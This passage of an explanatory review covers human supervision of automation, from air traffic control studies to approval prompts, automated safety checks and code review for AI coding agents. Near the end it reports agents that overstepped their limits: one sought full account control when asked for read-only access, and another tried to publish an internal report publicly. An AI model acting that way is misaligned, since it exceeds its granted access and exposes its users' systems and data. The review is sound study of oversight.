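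Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the two ratings before each failure with the student's own average, to see whether a change in the student's state predicted what she did next. Griffiths had made the same comparison in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), with 102 participants and only the more automated system, and got different results.

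| Change from the person's own average | Result in 2022 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More trust | Slower response, among people with average or high trust | More missed conflicts resolved |
| More fatigue | Faster response, among people who were less tired than most | Fewer missed conflicts resolved |
| More workload | No effect | Fewer missed conflicts resolved |

The results for trust do not strictly contradict each other, because one concerns speed and the other the number of conflicts resolved, and a person could respond more slowly but still in time. The difference in the workload results is harder to explain, because the first study found no effect of workload on either measure. The change in equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the predictions in the 2025 study did not depend on which kind of automation the student had.

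Griffiths and colleagues hope that work systems could eventually use such ratings to change the division of work before an operator becomes likely to miss something. For example, a control centre might give a tired controller fewer aircraft. It would be premature to use trust ratings this way, because the results conflict: rising trust was a warning sign in 2022 but a good sign in 2025. Controllers would also need a less disruptive way to report their state, because they can't pause real traffic every three minutes to fill in a form.

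## Displays and divisions of work that support awareness

Designers can try to prepare operators for automation failures by showing them more information or by leaving them more of the work. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares the two approaches. Operators who do more of the work should cope better when automation fails, but they benefit less from it when it works. A better display might help with failures without reducing that benefit, so Wickens calls it a possible "free lunch".

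### What a transparent display shows

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army report, divides transparency into three levels. The last column of the table gives an invented example for an air traffic controller.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The automation's current state, goals and proposed action | Turn this aircraft 20 degrees right to shorten its route |
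| 2 | The reasons for the action and the limits it has to respect | The new route stays clear of a military area; the wind data are from 10:00 |
| 3 | The expected result and how uncertain it is | Saves four minutes; the nearest aircraft passes 8 miles away, give or take 2 |

These levels resemble Endsley's levels of awareness, but they don't build on each other in the same way. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result. These levels are also separate from the six levels of cognitive control, since a display can give reasons for turning one aircraft or for limiting traffic in a whole sector.

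Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to always increase trust. If the display shows that the wind data are three hours old, the controller should trust the route less. They expect extra information to raise workload, because the operator has to read it. To limit the added workload, they suggest having the computer do the harder calculations and having designers combine information into graphics.

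### Ecological interfaces

Ecological interface design, which Rasmussen and Vicente developed, takes the graphic approach furthest. The designer first describes the process as an abstraction hierarchy, from its purpose down to its physical parts. The display then shows the links between the levels, so the operator does not have to work them out. It represents abstract properties with visible features such as line thickness or icon size.

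An ecological display might show the drone district that looked 80 per cent full on a heat map as two bars, one for each height. The lower height held 28 drones and the upper height 12, although each could safely hold 25. The length of each bar would represent capacity, with each drone filling one twenty-fifth of it and a line marking the limit of 20. The operator would see that the lower bar was overflowing, that the upper one was about half empty, and that moving eight drones up would bring both to the line. If she clicked on part of a bar, the map would highlight the drones it represented. She could then move from a trade-off (level 4) to single objects (level 1) and back without calculating anything. If strong wind reduced the capacity, the bars would shrink, so she would also see why a district with the same number of drones had become too full.

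An ecological display mostly shows the process and its limits, so it remains useful when the automation is off, but it does not necessarily show what the automation will do next. Such a display might have made it obvious to the Asiana crew that their aircraft was losing both height and speed with its engines at idle. They would still have needed to know what HOLD meant to understand why the autothrottle was not responding.

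Designers can also show only the relationships they know about and have sensors for. A faulty sensor will distort the display, but operators may notice the fault if the display includes related measurements that no longer agree.

### Does showing more help?

The most relevant experiment for air traffic control is described in Wickens's slides, which combine results from two studies by Fitri Trapsilawati. All 48 participants had some air traffic control experience. They used an aid that recommended ways to resolve conflicts and was always right until it recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into another's path. This new conflict is easy to miss on an ordinary radar screen, which shows traffic from above. Half the participants also had a side view that showed the aircraft's heights.

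Participants with the side view did slightly better in routine work and much better when the aid first failed. They also scored higher on a freeze probe of awareness. This evidence is valuable because few studies of displays have measured both awareness and the response to a first failure. The side view showed the traffic, not the aid's reasoning. Wickens counts a clear view of the automation's raw data as transparency, and the result supports that kind, but it doesn't show whether a written explanation of the advice would have worked as well.

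Other experiments have tested explanations more directly. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, with advice from an automated aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. For half the missions, they saw how the aid weighed qualities such as speed and fuel use. For the other half, they also saw how it had allowed for conditions such as rain, and how these would affect each vehicle. With the fuller display, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found the same three benefits.

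People with the fuller display had more to read but found the task easier, probably because the display did calculations that they would otherwise have had to do in their heads. Chen and colleagues had recommended that displays do this. If so, some of the benefit came from help with the task and not from insight into the automation.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Chen, Barnes and colleagues had reported that performance consistently improved with transparency in experiments on two military systems, and several later reviews linked transparency to more accurate use of automation without extra time or workload. Transparent displays differ greatly, so the average may combine some that help a lot with others that don't help at all. In Vogl and colleagues' test with army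 pilots, for example, comprehension was worse with the extra panel than without it.

The type of information seems to matter. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) used a simulated task in which people had to avoid collisions between ships. Participants did better if the instructions explained beforehand which features of the situation the aid considered, which gave them nothing extra to read during the task. Showing estimates of the aid's confidence beside each recommendation did not help. The 2024 experiment with students also found no overall benefit from confidence estimates. When the estimates were lower, students rejected more of the aid's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice.

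### When an explanation is too convincing

An explanation can improve a person's decisions overall and still make her worse at catching errors. Suppose a controller receives 100 recommendations, of which 75 are correct. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice she accepts | 60 of 75 | 70 of 75 |
| Wrong advice she rejects | 15 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
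| Right decisions in total | 75 | 82 |

With explanations, she makes seven more right decisions but also follows wrong advice three more times. If rejecting good advice adds a few minutes of flying time and accepting bad advice could cause a collision, she is better off without the explanations.

Real experiments have found a similar pattern. The 2024 paper describes two earlier studies in which transparency helped people accept correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. In a third study it describes, people rejected wrong advice less often than before.

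This makes sense because an explanation often has the same gap as the advice. If an aid leaves out an aircraft, its explanation for recommending a climb will leave it out too. The side view in the air traffic experiment avoided this by showing the aircraft that the aid had left out. To help people catch errors, it therefore seems safer to show the facts that could contradict the advice than to show only the argument for it.

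### The JARVIS cockpit assistant

Most of the evidence on explanations comes from students, so trials with professionals are important. In autumn 2025, the German Aerospace Center tested an AI assistant with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator. Collins Aerospace and Boeing built the assistant, one of three from the European project JARVIS. The other two are for air traffic controllers and airport operators, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*.

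Each pilot flew three situations, once with the assistant and once without. During taxi and take-off, the assistant followed the radio conversation and helped the pilot comply with air traffic control's instructions. In cruise it supported awareness and decisions, and towards the end of the flight it helped prepare for landing. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions about the rest of the flight, and measured workload and awareness. They also wanted to know how much pilots need to be told about the AI to trust it. The researchers were still evaluating the data when DLR (2025) described the test that November.

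Since every pilot flew both with and without the assistant, 21 pilots are enough to detect a fairly large average effect (about 0.6 standard deviations or more), but too few to rule out rare problems. If the assistant would lead one pilot in twenty into a serious mistake, there is about a one in three chance that none of the 21 would make it. This matters because the project team also has in mind airliners with only one pilot at the controls and no colleague there to notice a mistake.

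### Leaving the operator some of the traffic

Automation that chooses actions seems especially risky for awareness, but air traffic controllers may also lose awareness when software only finds conflicts and leaves them to choose the solutions. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which automating only conflict detection reduced controllers' awareness and led to poorer solutions.

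One proposal for air traffic control is to divide the work by aircraft. Software would direct some simple flights entirely, and the controller would do all the work for the rest, so she would keep practising the whole job. The software would follow simple rules that resemble controllers' own methods, so its decisions should also need less explanation. The proposal draws on the work of a control centre in Maastricht that directs high-altitude traffic over parts of four countries.

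Dividing aircraft between a controller and software is difficult because conflicts involve pairs of aircraft. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs. If the controller hands six of them to the software, she handles both aircraft in 15 pairs, the software handles both in another 15, and the remaining 36 are mixed. The aircraft in most of these pairs will never come close to each other, but when those in a mixed pair do, the controller suddenly needs to know about an aircraft she had handed over.

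She may no longer have it in mind. In an earlier simulation, six controllers could delegate individual flights, and they seemed to pay less attention to the ones they had delegated. De Rooij and colleagues suspect that these flights had dropped out of their mental picture. They consider three ways to handle a mixed conflict:

- The controller solves it herself or hands over her aircraft as well.
- The software proposes a solution, which she can accept or reject.
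- The software steers its own aircraft around hers.

The third takes the least attention, but it can lead to a longer detour because only one of the two aircraft may move.

Delegating only flights that need no action would avoid many of these conflicts. Researchers proposed a version of this in the 1990s, but it saved little work because controllers already paid such flights little attention. To save much effort, the controller has to give up some flights that need active control, and she is more likely to need to know about those flights later.

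### Shifting tasks as workload changes

Adaptive automation changes the division of work during the task, usually in response to the operator's workload, as the army pilots' system did. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. Effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean improvement.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
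|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety, including awareness and recovery from failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

These are useful gains, but the figures are approximate. All three intervals have the same width, which would be a surprising coincidence, since different sets of studies measured the three outcomes. The safety figure also combines awareness with how well people dealt with failures, so we can't tell which improved. Part of the reduction in workload is unsurprising because some of the comparisons were with people who had no automation.

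The benefits also depended on what triggered a change in the division of work. Johnson found the largest benefits when systems responded to operators' state, such as their workload, and the smallest when systems responded to their performance. Some operators found it stressful that the machine might take over whenever their performance slipped.

### Controllers' requirements in the CODA project

CODA, a European research project, designed an adaptive assistant for air traffic controllers. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe its rules. The assistant has three modes:

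- **Manual:** it only monitors and informs.
- **Proactive-Light:** it offers to take a task and waits for approval, much like a request in the Reduced Autonomy Workspace.
- **Proactive-Strong:** it takes the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto this.

The automation may take only non-critical tasks. For example, it could suggest a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but not one that keeps two aircraft apart.

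To choose a mode, the software rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), both now and in the near future. For each of the three, it calculates:

score = (weight of the present × present rating) + (weight of the future × predicted rating)

The two weights add up to 1. If they are equal, and traffic is medium (2) now but will soon be high (3), the traffic score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. If this is the highest of the three scores and stays above a set threshold for long enough, the assistant moves up a mode. The threshold for moving back down is lower, which keeps the assistant from switching back and forth. The assistant can enter the strongest mode only if it has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

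Using the highest score could also move the assistant up a mode when a controller is drowsy in a quiet sector, which would leave her with even less to keep her alert.

Eight experienced controllers, all instructors at a French aviation university, discussed the design in three workshops of two to four controllers each. They thought five seconds was much too short for a veto and preferred 10 or 15. They also wanted to take a task back at any time before the assistant started it. They wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, which is how far ahead they plan. They asked for a symbol beside any value the assistant changed, and for a simple fatigue warning instead of a constant display of their mental state. They did not want to lose time checking the assistant's work, and they recommended using the assistant in moderation to keep up their skills.

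Workshops this small are good for finding problems, because one experienced controller is enough to point out that nobody can judge a handover in five seconds. But eight people can't show how widely controllers share these preferences, and none of them used the assistant to manage real traffic, so we don't know whether 15 seconds would be enough.

The project also ran a simulation with four controllers in Madrid in March 2025. Sensors recorded their brain activity, and the assistant allocated whole flights to AI. Bonelli (2025) reports in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* that vigilance and awareness improved, stress and fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts at peak times. Workload did not change significantly, partly because the controllers were still learning the system and partly because they had to monitor the flights allocated to AI.

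With four controllers, even a perfectly consistent result is weak evidence. If the assistant had no effect and each controller was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still change in the same direction one time in eight. The project also measured awareness by questionnaire, which has the usual weaknesses of self-ratings.

### Regular practice and regular questions

Another approach is to hand the task back to the operator at intervals, even when nothing requires it. Johnson reports that people who periodically took part in the work noticed critical changes more reliably than those under constant high automation. It is less clear whether this preserves skill. Only two of the 35 studies tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference with adaptive automation, and the other found a slight decline.

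Periodic manual control also has drawbacks. A controller who spaces arrivals by hand for ten minutes of every hour spends that time on work the software could do better, and she adds two handovers an hour.

In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) of Delft University of Technology had people watch fully automated air traffic and answer yes-or-no questions shown on a panel. This in effect used awareness probes to maintain awareness instead of measuring it. The eight participants were four staff members and four students who knew the simulator, and none were professional controllers.

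A question appeared every 100 seconds, and participants had 30 seconds to answer it. In some sessions the questions were about facts and their meaning, such as whether a particular aircraft was heavy. In others they were about meaning and prediction, such as how soon a conflict would become critical. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded, the automation and the questions stopped, and the participant took over.

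Workload rose sharply at the takeover, but after the longer wait it rose less for participants who had answered the more demanding questions. The type of question did not significantly affect how well participants controlled the traffic, and none of them let two aircraft come too close.

Every session included questions, so the experiment compared two kinds of question and can't show that either is better than simply watching. Participants also didn't have to discover the failure themselves, which is often the hardest part, because the alarm alerted them to it. With eight people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on performance. Kim and colleagues concluded that the questions might be too distracting for real operations and better suited to training. They also pointed out that answering questions gives no practice in controlling aircraft.

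### Pritchett's case against monitoring

All of these remedies try to make people better at supervising automation. Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, argued at a 2026 conference that supervising is the wrong job for them. She said people are poor at watching for rare failures (Aerospace America, 2026) and cited a 1951 National Research Council report, apparently the one that contained Fitts's lists of what people and machines do better.

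Part of her argument is that, under US rules, a pilot can delegate authority to automation but remains responsible for the safety of the flight. Most automation can't detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the pilot, so the pilot has to wait for something to go wrong and then intervene in time, often with little practice and incomplete information.

She also thinks that accident statistics understate what pilots contribute. In just over half of accidents, something technical fails that the pilots are unable to fix. But malfunctions occur on about 20 per cent of normal flights, and pilots usually deal with them without anyone else noticing. A design that keeps pilots from flying may therefore weaken a safeguard that rarely appears in the records.

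Pritchett wants automation to behave more like a good colleague. It should announce what it is doing and why, explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp quickly, adapt when goals change, and ask for help as it nears its limits. She would give it dull work, such as routine radio calls and broad checks of the aircraft's systems, and leave pilots more of the flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued a safety alert encouraging pilots to fly by hand more often.

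This would reverse the usual arrangement, in which the machine does the work and the person checks it. The idea is attractive where people can do the main task well and in time, but less suitable for managing hundreds of drones, which nobody could steer by hand.

Asking for help also works only if the automation can detect that it needs help. The MCAS system on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor, so when that sensor was wrong, the system followed its rule correctly and nothing triggered a request for the pilots' help. Software that compared the sensor with the aircraft's second one of the same kind could have detected the disagreement at once. This supports Pritchett's view that machines should do more of the checking, but somebody still has to think of each check in advance. Pilots will have to deal with the failures that nobody thought of, and they are likely to do so better if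 they have been flying the aircraft rather than only watching it.

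## Approving and reviewing the work of AI agents

Many programmers now monitor AI agents, which is the kind of work Pritchett wants to spare pilots. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. The programmer tells the agent what she wants, and the agent does most of the work, stopping now and then to ask for her permission or opinion. She is the operator, though people in software usually call her the user.

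She makes most of her decisions at three moments. At an approval prompt, she decides whether the agent may take one action, such as running a command. In a plan review, she decides before the work starts whether the agent's approach is right. In a code review, she or a colleague reads the finished change and decides whether to add it to the product.

### A single command

Suppose a shop's records show two payments for some orders, and the owner asks an agent to fix this. A few minutes later, the agent asks for permission to run a command that deletes the second record of every repeated payment. The command will delete exactly those records, and the owner has to decide whether to approve it.

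Whether deleting the extra records is reasonable depends on how they got there. If the shop charged each customer once and its software recorded the payment twice, deleting the extras is reasonable. If the shop really charged people twice, deleting them will destroy the list of customers who are owed refunds, and the shop will go on overcharging.

| Level | What the owner might have to decide |
|---|---|
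| 6. Frames | Did customers pay twice, or did the software record one payment twice? |
| 5. Effects | Is the aim to correct the books or to refund customers? |
| 4. Values | How much risk of losing data is a quick fix worth? |
| 3. Generic plans | Should the agent delete repeated records or mark them and keep them? |
| 2. Implementations | Should it do this now, on the live database, or first on a copy? |
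| 1. Physical objects | May it run this command on this table? |

(Lundberg and Johansson developed the levels mainly for physical processes, so putting a database table at level 1 stretches the term a little.)

The prompt covers only level 1, the bottom row, but the owner's decision is at level 6, the top row. She must infer the rest, like the tower controller who had to infer from a label that an aircraft was ready to land. She could settle the question by comparing a few payments with the shop's bank statement, but nothing in the command would lead her to do so.

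A plan would help her more. If the agent writes "these look like recording errors, so I will delete the repeats", she can see what it has assumed and what she needs to check. A code review would show her the changed lines, mostly at levels 1 and 2, and she would have to infer the purpose from them. Here it would also come too late, because the records would be gone.

### What people do with prompts and plans

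*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70 per cent of the planning decisions in a session but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. So users seem to engage much more with plans than with commands.

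These figures don't show that users are careless about commands or good at judging plans. Most commands are harmless, so a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly all of them. And a user may reject a good plan because she has changed her mind or wants something slightly different. Researchers have to plant errors to find out how well people catch them.

Anthropic tested whether people would catch dangerous commands, and whether its automated check, a program that classifies each action as safe or risky, would catch the same ones. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. During the task, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt per tester with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Two cells in this table are calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

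| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89 per cent. Requiring a tester's approval on top of the automated check would have stopped only six more of these commands. Testers rejected about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found with reliable automation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

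The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may do better with their own files. But the gap is so large that the automated check would probably still outperform them. There was no equivalent test with a bad plan, so we don't know whether people catch more errors when reviewing plans.

Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By June 2026, about half of the people who used the agent from a command line had written a rule approving certain commands in advance. Many had approved any command that starts with "python". Users need some knowledge of programming to see how much this seemingly narrow rule lets the agent do, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

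In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team plans. The check mainly looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent usually looks for a safer route after a block, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to prompting the user. She may then get her first prompt in an hour just when the agent has repeatedly tried something risky, and she'll have to find out what it has been doing before she can answer sensibly.

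The change fits Pritchett's advice to give machines the dull checking. The user is left to judge whether the work serves her goal, since an agent can work safely but build the wrong thing. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes five roles a user can have. It argues that developers can choose the user's role independently of the agent's capability, since they can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. The last column below is an inference about awareness and does not come from the essay. "Operator" here means only a user who directs the work herself, a narrower meaning than it has elsewhere.

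| Role | Division of work | What the user mainly needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | She plans and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request | What she would need without the agent, and whether its suggestions are right |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and she can take over at any time | Who is doing what, how far the agent has got, and what it does badly |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her preferences and advice | Her goals, the agent's plan, and what each option would lead to |
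| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important action | What the action will do, why the agent needs it, and whether she can undo it |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read its logs or switch it off | Which signs justify stopping it, and what stopping would leave unfinished |

The essay describes how an agent would handle the same request, for a research report about generative AI, in each of the five user roles. If the user is a consultant, the agent might ask her what she wants from the report before choosing a format. If she is an approver, the agent chooses a bulleted document and asks her to confirm. Both conversations are about the report's format, but the consultant has to think about the report's purpose, while the approver can just agree.

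An approver may also see the agent's plan, but only for information. The agent asks for her consent when it needs a password, for example, but not when it decides which evidence to use. She could therefore approve every request without judging the plan. The essay leaves open how to keep approvers from accepting requests without scrutiny, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are important enough to ask about.

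Like EASA's levels for aviation, a role shows how much authority a person has but not what that authority covers. Someone who approves plans needs different knowledge from someone who approves commands.

### Old ironies and passive supervisors

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that Bainbridge's problems recur with AI. People still lose skills and awareness when they supervise, and they still have to step in when the system fails. She adds five ironies of her own:

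- AI is still not very intelligent, so people have to make up for its limits.
- The more it adapts, the harder it is to keep an accurate mental model of it.
- The more capable it is, the less able people are to notice that their own awareness is poor and compensate.
- Its biases are hidden, and people tend to start from its recommendation and look for reasons to agree.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it, because fluent answers lack cues such as where a fact came from and how old it is.

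The first is badly out of date. Endsley was writing about systems like the early ChatGPT, and Anthropic notes that models can now complete software tasks that would take a person hours. The others don't depend on AI being weak. For example, a user who had learned that Claude Code waits for permission needed a new mental model when the default changed.

Endsley bases her argument on other people's research, much of it on older automation or cars. For the third irony, she cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent believed the automation improved their awareness and 45 per cent reported more complacency. Some drivers may have been right on both counts, since a driver can look around more at some times and pay less attention at others. The survey suggests a problem for people who supervise agents too, but it didn't measure their awareness or complacency.

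*How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) argues that designers often automate a decision when they mean to support it. If a system analyses a case and recommends an answer, the person starts from that answer and works backwards to judge whether it makes sense. She risks becoming a passive supervisor, although officially she still makes the decision.

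Asking the owner to make her own judgement first may help, but she still has to reconcile it with an analysis she took no part in. Holmberg and colleagues also discuss systems that ask questions, or that present evidence for and against several explanations without recommending one. For example, the shop's agent might report that the bank shows one payment per order, which suggests a recording error, but that two customers have complained about being overcharged. The owner would then have to decide what had happened before deciding what to delete.

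They call such deliberate slowing down "friction", and accept that it isn't worth having in every low-stakes or urgent task. Their paper is conceptual and has no data of its own. Permission prompts are also friction, and the testers mostly clicked through them, so friction is probably more useful if it makes people think about the decision they face.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users rely less on prompts. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40 per cent. But they also interrupt it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

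The company interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the increase may arise because users who have switched the prompts off have to interrupt to stop a bad action, while users who approve each action can refuse it. We also don't know how many errors either group missed.

In 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of its stops), which is roughly a level 3 decision. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Like a request in the Reduced Autonomy Workspace, such a question can bring a decision to the user at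 a useful level, but it cannot help when the agent is wrong and shows no sign of doubt.

The user's knowledge of the problem also seems to matter. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, 15 per cent of sessions ended in verified success when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28 to 33 per cent when the user was rated intermediate or better. This expertise need not be in programming. An accountant who knows which rules a calculation must follow can catch a mistake without being able to write the program.

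However, an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it based the expertise rating partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went well could therefore have made its user look more expert.

### Code review when output doubles

The best evidence on reviewing comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they become part of the product. Output per person had roughly doubled by April 2026, when about 90 per cent of the changes were labelled as AI-written.

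The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

As a rough estimate from these figures, the company later had 310 changes for every 100 it had before. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245.

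A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it silently. Inattention alone does not explain the decline, because the company chose to send some changes through automatic approval. AI-written changes were also about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same person in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to acceptance.

The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They are right not to claim more, because someone has to notice a fault before developers can reverse it, and a smaller share of the changes now got a human review. Counting reversals also misses slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Still, the share of reversals would probably have risen if the extra changes had been full of obvious faults.

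The evidence from public software projects is less consistent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors who did not own the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This is worrying because these contributors are less likely to know what else a change might affect.

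*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Another person reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents may explain only part of the difference.

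All three studies counted reviews but did not test what reviewers understood. Researchers could test this with a freeze probe, hiding the code just after a reviewer approves a change and asking what the change does, what it assumes, and what might break. Review is also one of the ways developers learn how their product works, so a team that stops reading its code may have a poor mental model of it when something fails a year later.

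### Where the comparison with control rooms fails

An agent can usually wait for an answer, but an aircraft keeps moving while the controller thinks. At the company He and colleagues studied, much of the time pressure came from a management target and the number of changes waiting. An organisation can reduce this kind of pressure by accepting slower work.

Programmers can also undo much of what an agent does, because their tools keep earlier versions of the code. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and judged only 0.8 per cent irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It therefore often makes sense to let an agent work and check the result afterwards, though this would be dangerous with two aircraft on converging paths.

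Even at this low average rate, an agent that takes 40 actions per session will do something irreversible about once every three sessions. These actions most deserve the user's attention, if somebody can identify them beforehand. Undoing a change also gets harder once other work depends on it.

Agents are also harder to supervise because they can do so many different things. A controller mostly gives aircraft headings, heights, speeds and routes, so analysts can list most of what she needs to know. An agent with access to a company's computers can do almost anything an employee could do on them. Anthropic describes two cases in which the automated check stopped an agent. One agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full control of the account. Another failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website.

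People who ask for a report to be uploaded don't expect to decide whether it should become public, and a goal-directed task analysis of the job would probably not have included that decision. Limiting what agents can access may therefore be more effective than trying to list everything their supervisors should know.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

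- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Some uses of remote biometric identification also require two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

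These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

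The list covers both a lasting mental model of the system's limits and awareness of what the system is doing now. It would be hard to satisfy with a user who only observes, since she can stop the agent but can't correct it. The law requires that overseers be able to understand and intervene, but that doesn't guarantee that they will. All 1,053 testers could have rejected the dangerous command, but 910 approved it. Much will depend on the standards for effective oversight, most of which were still in development in October 2026.
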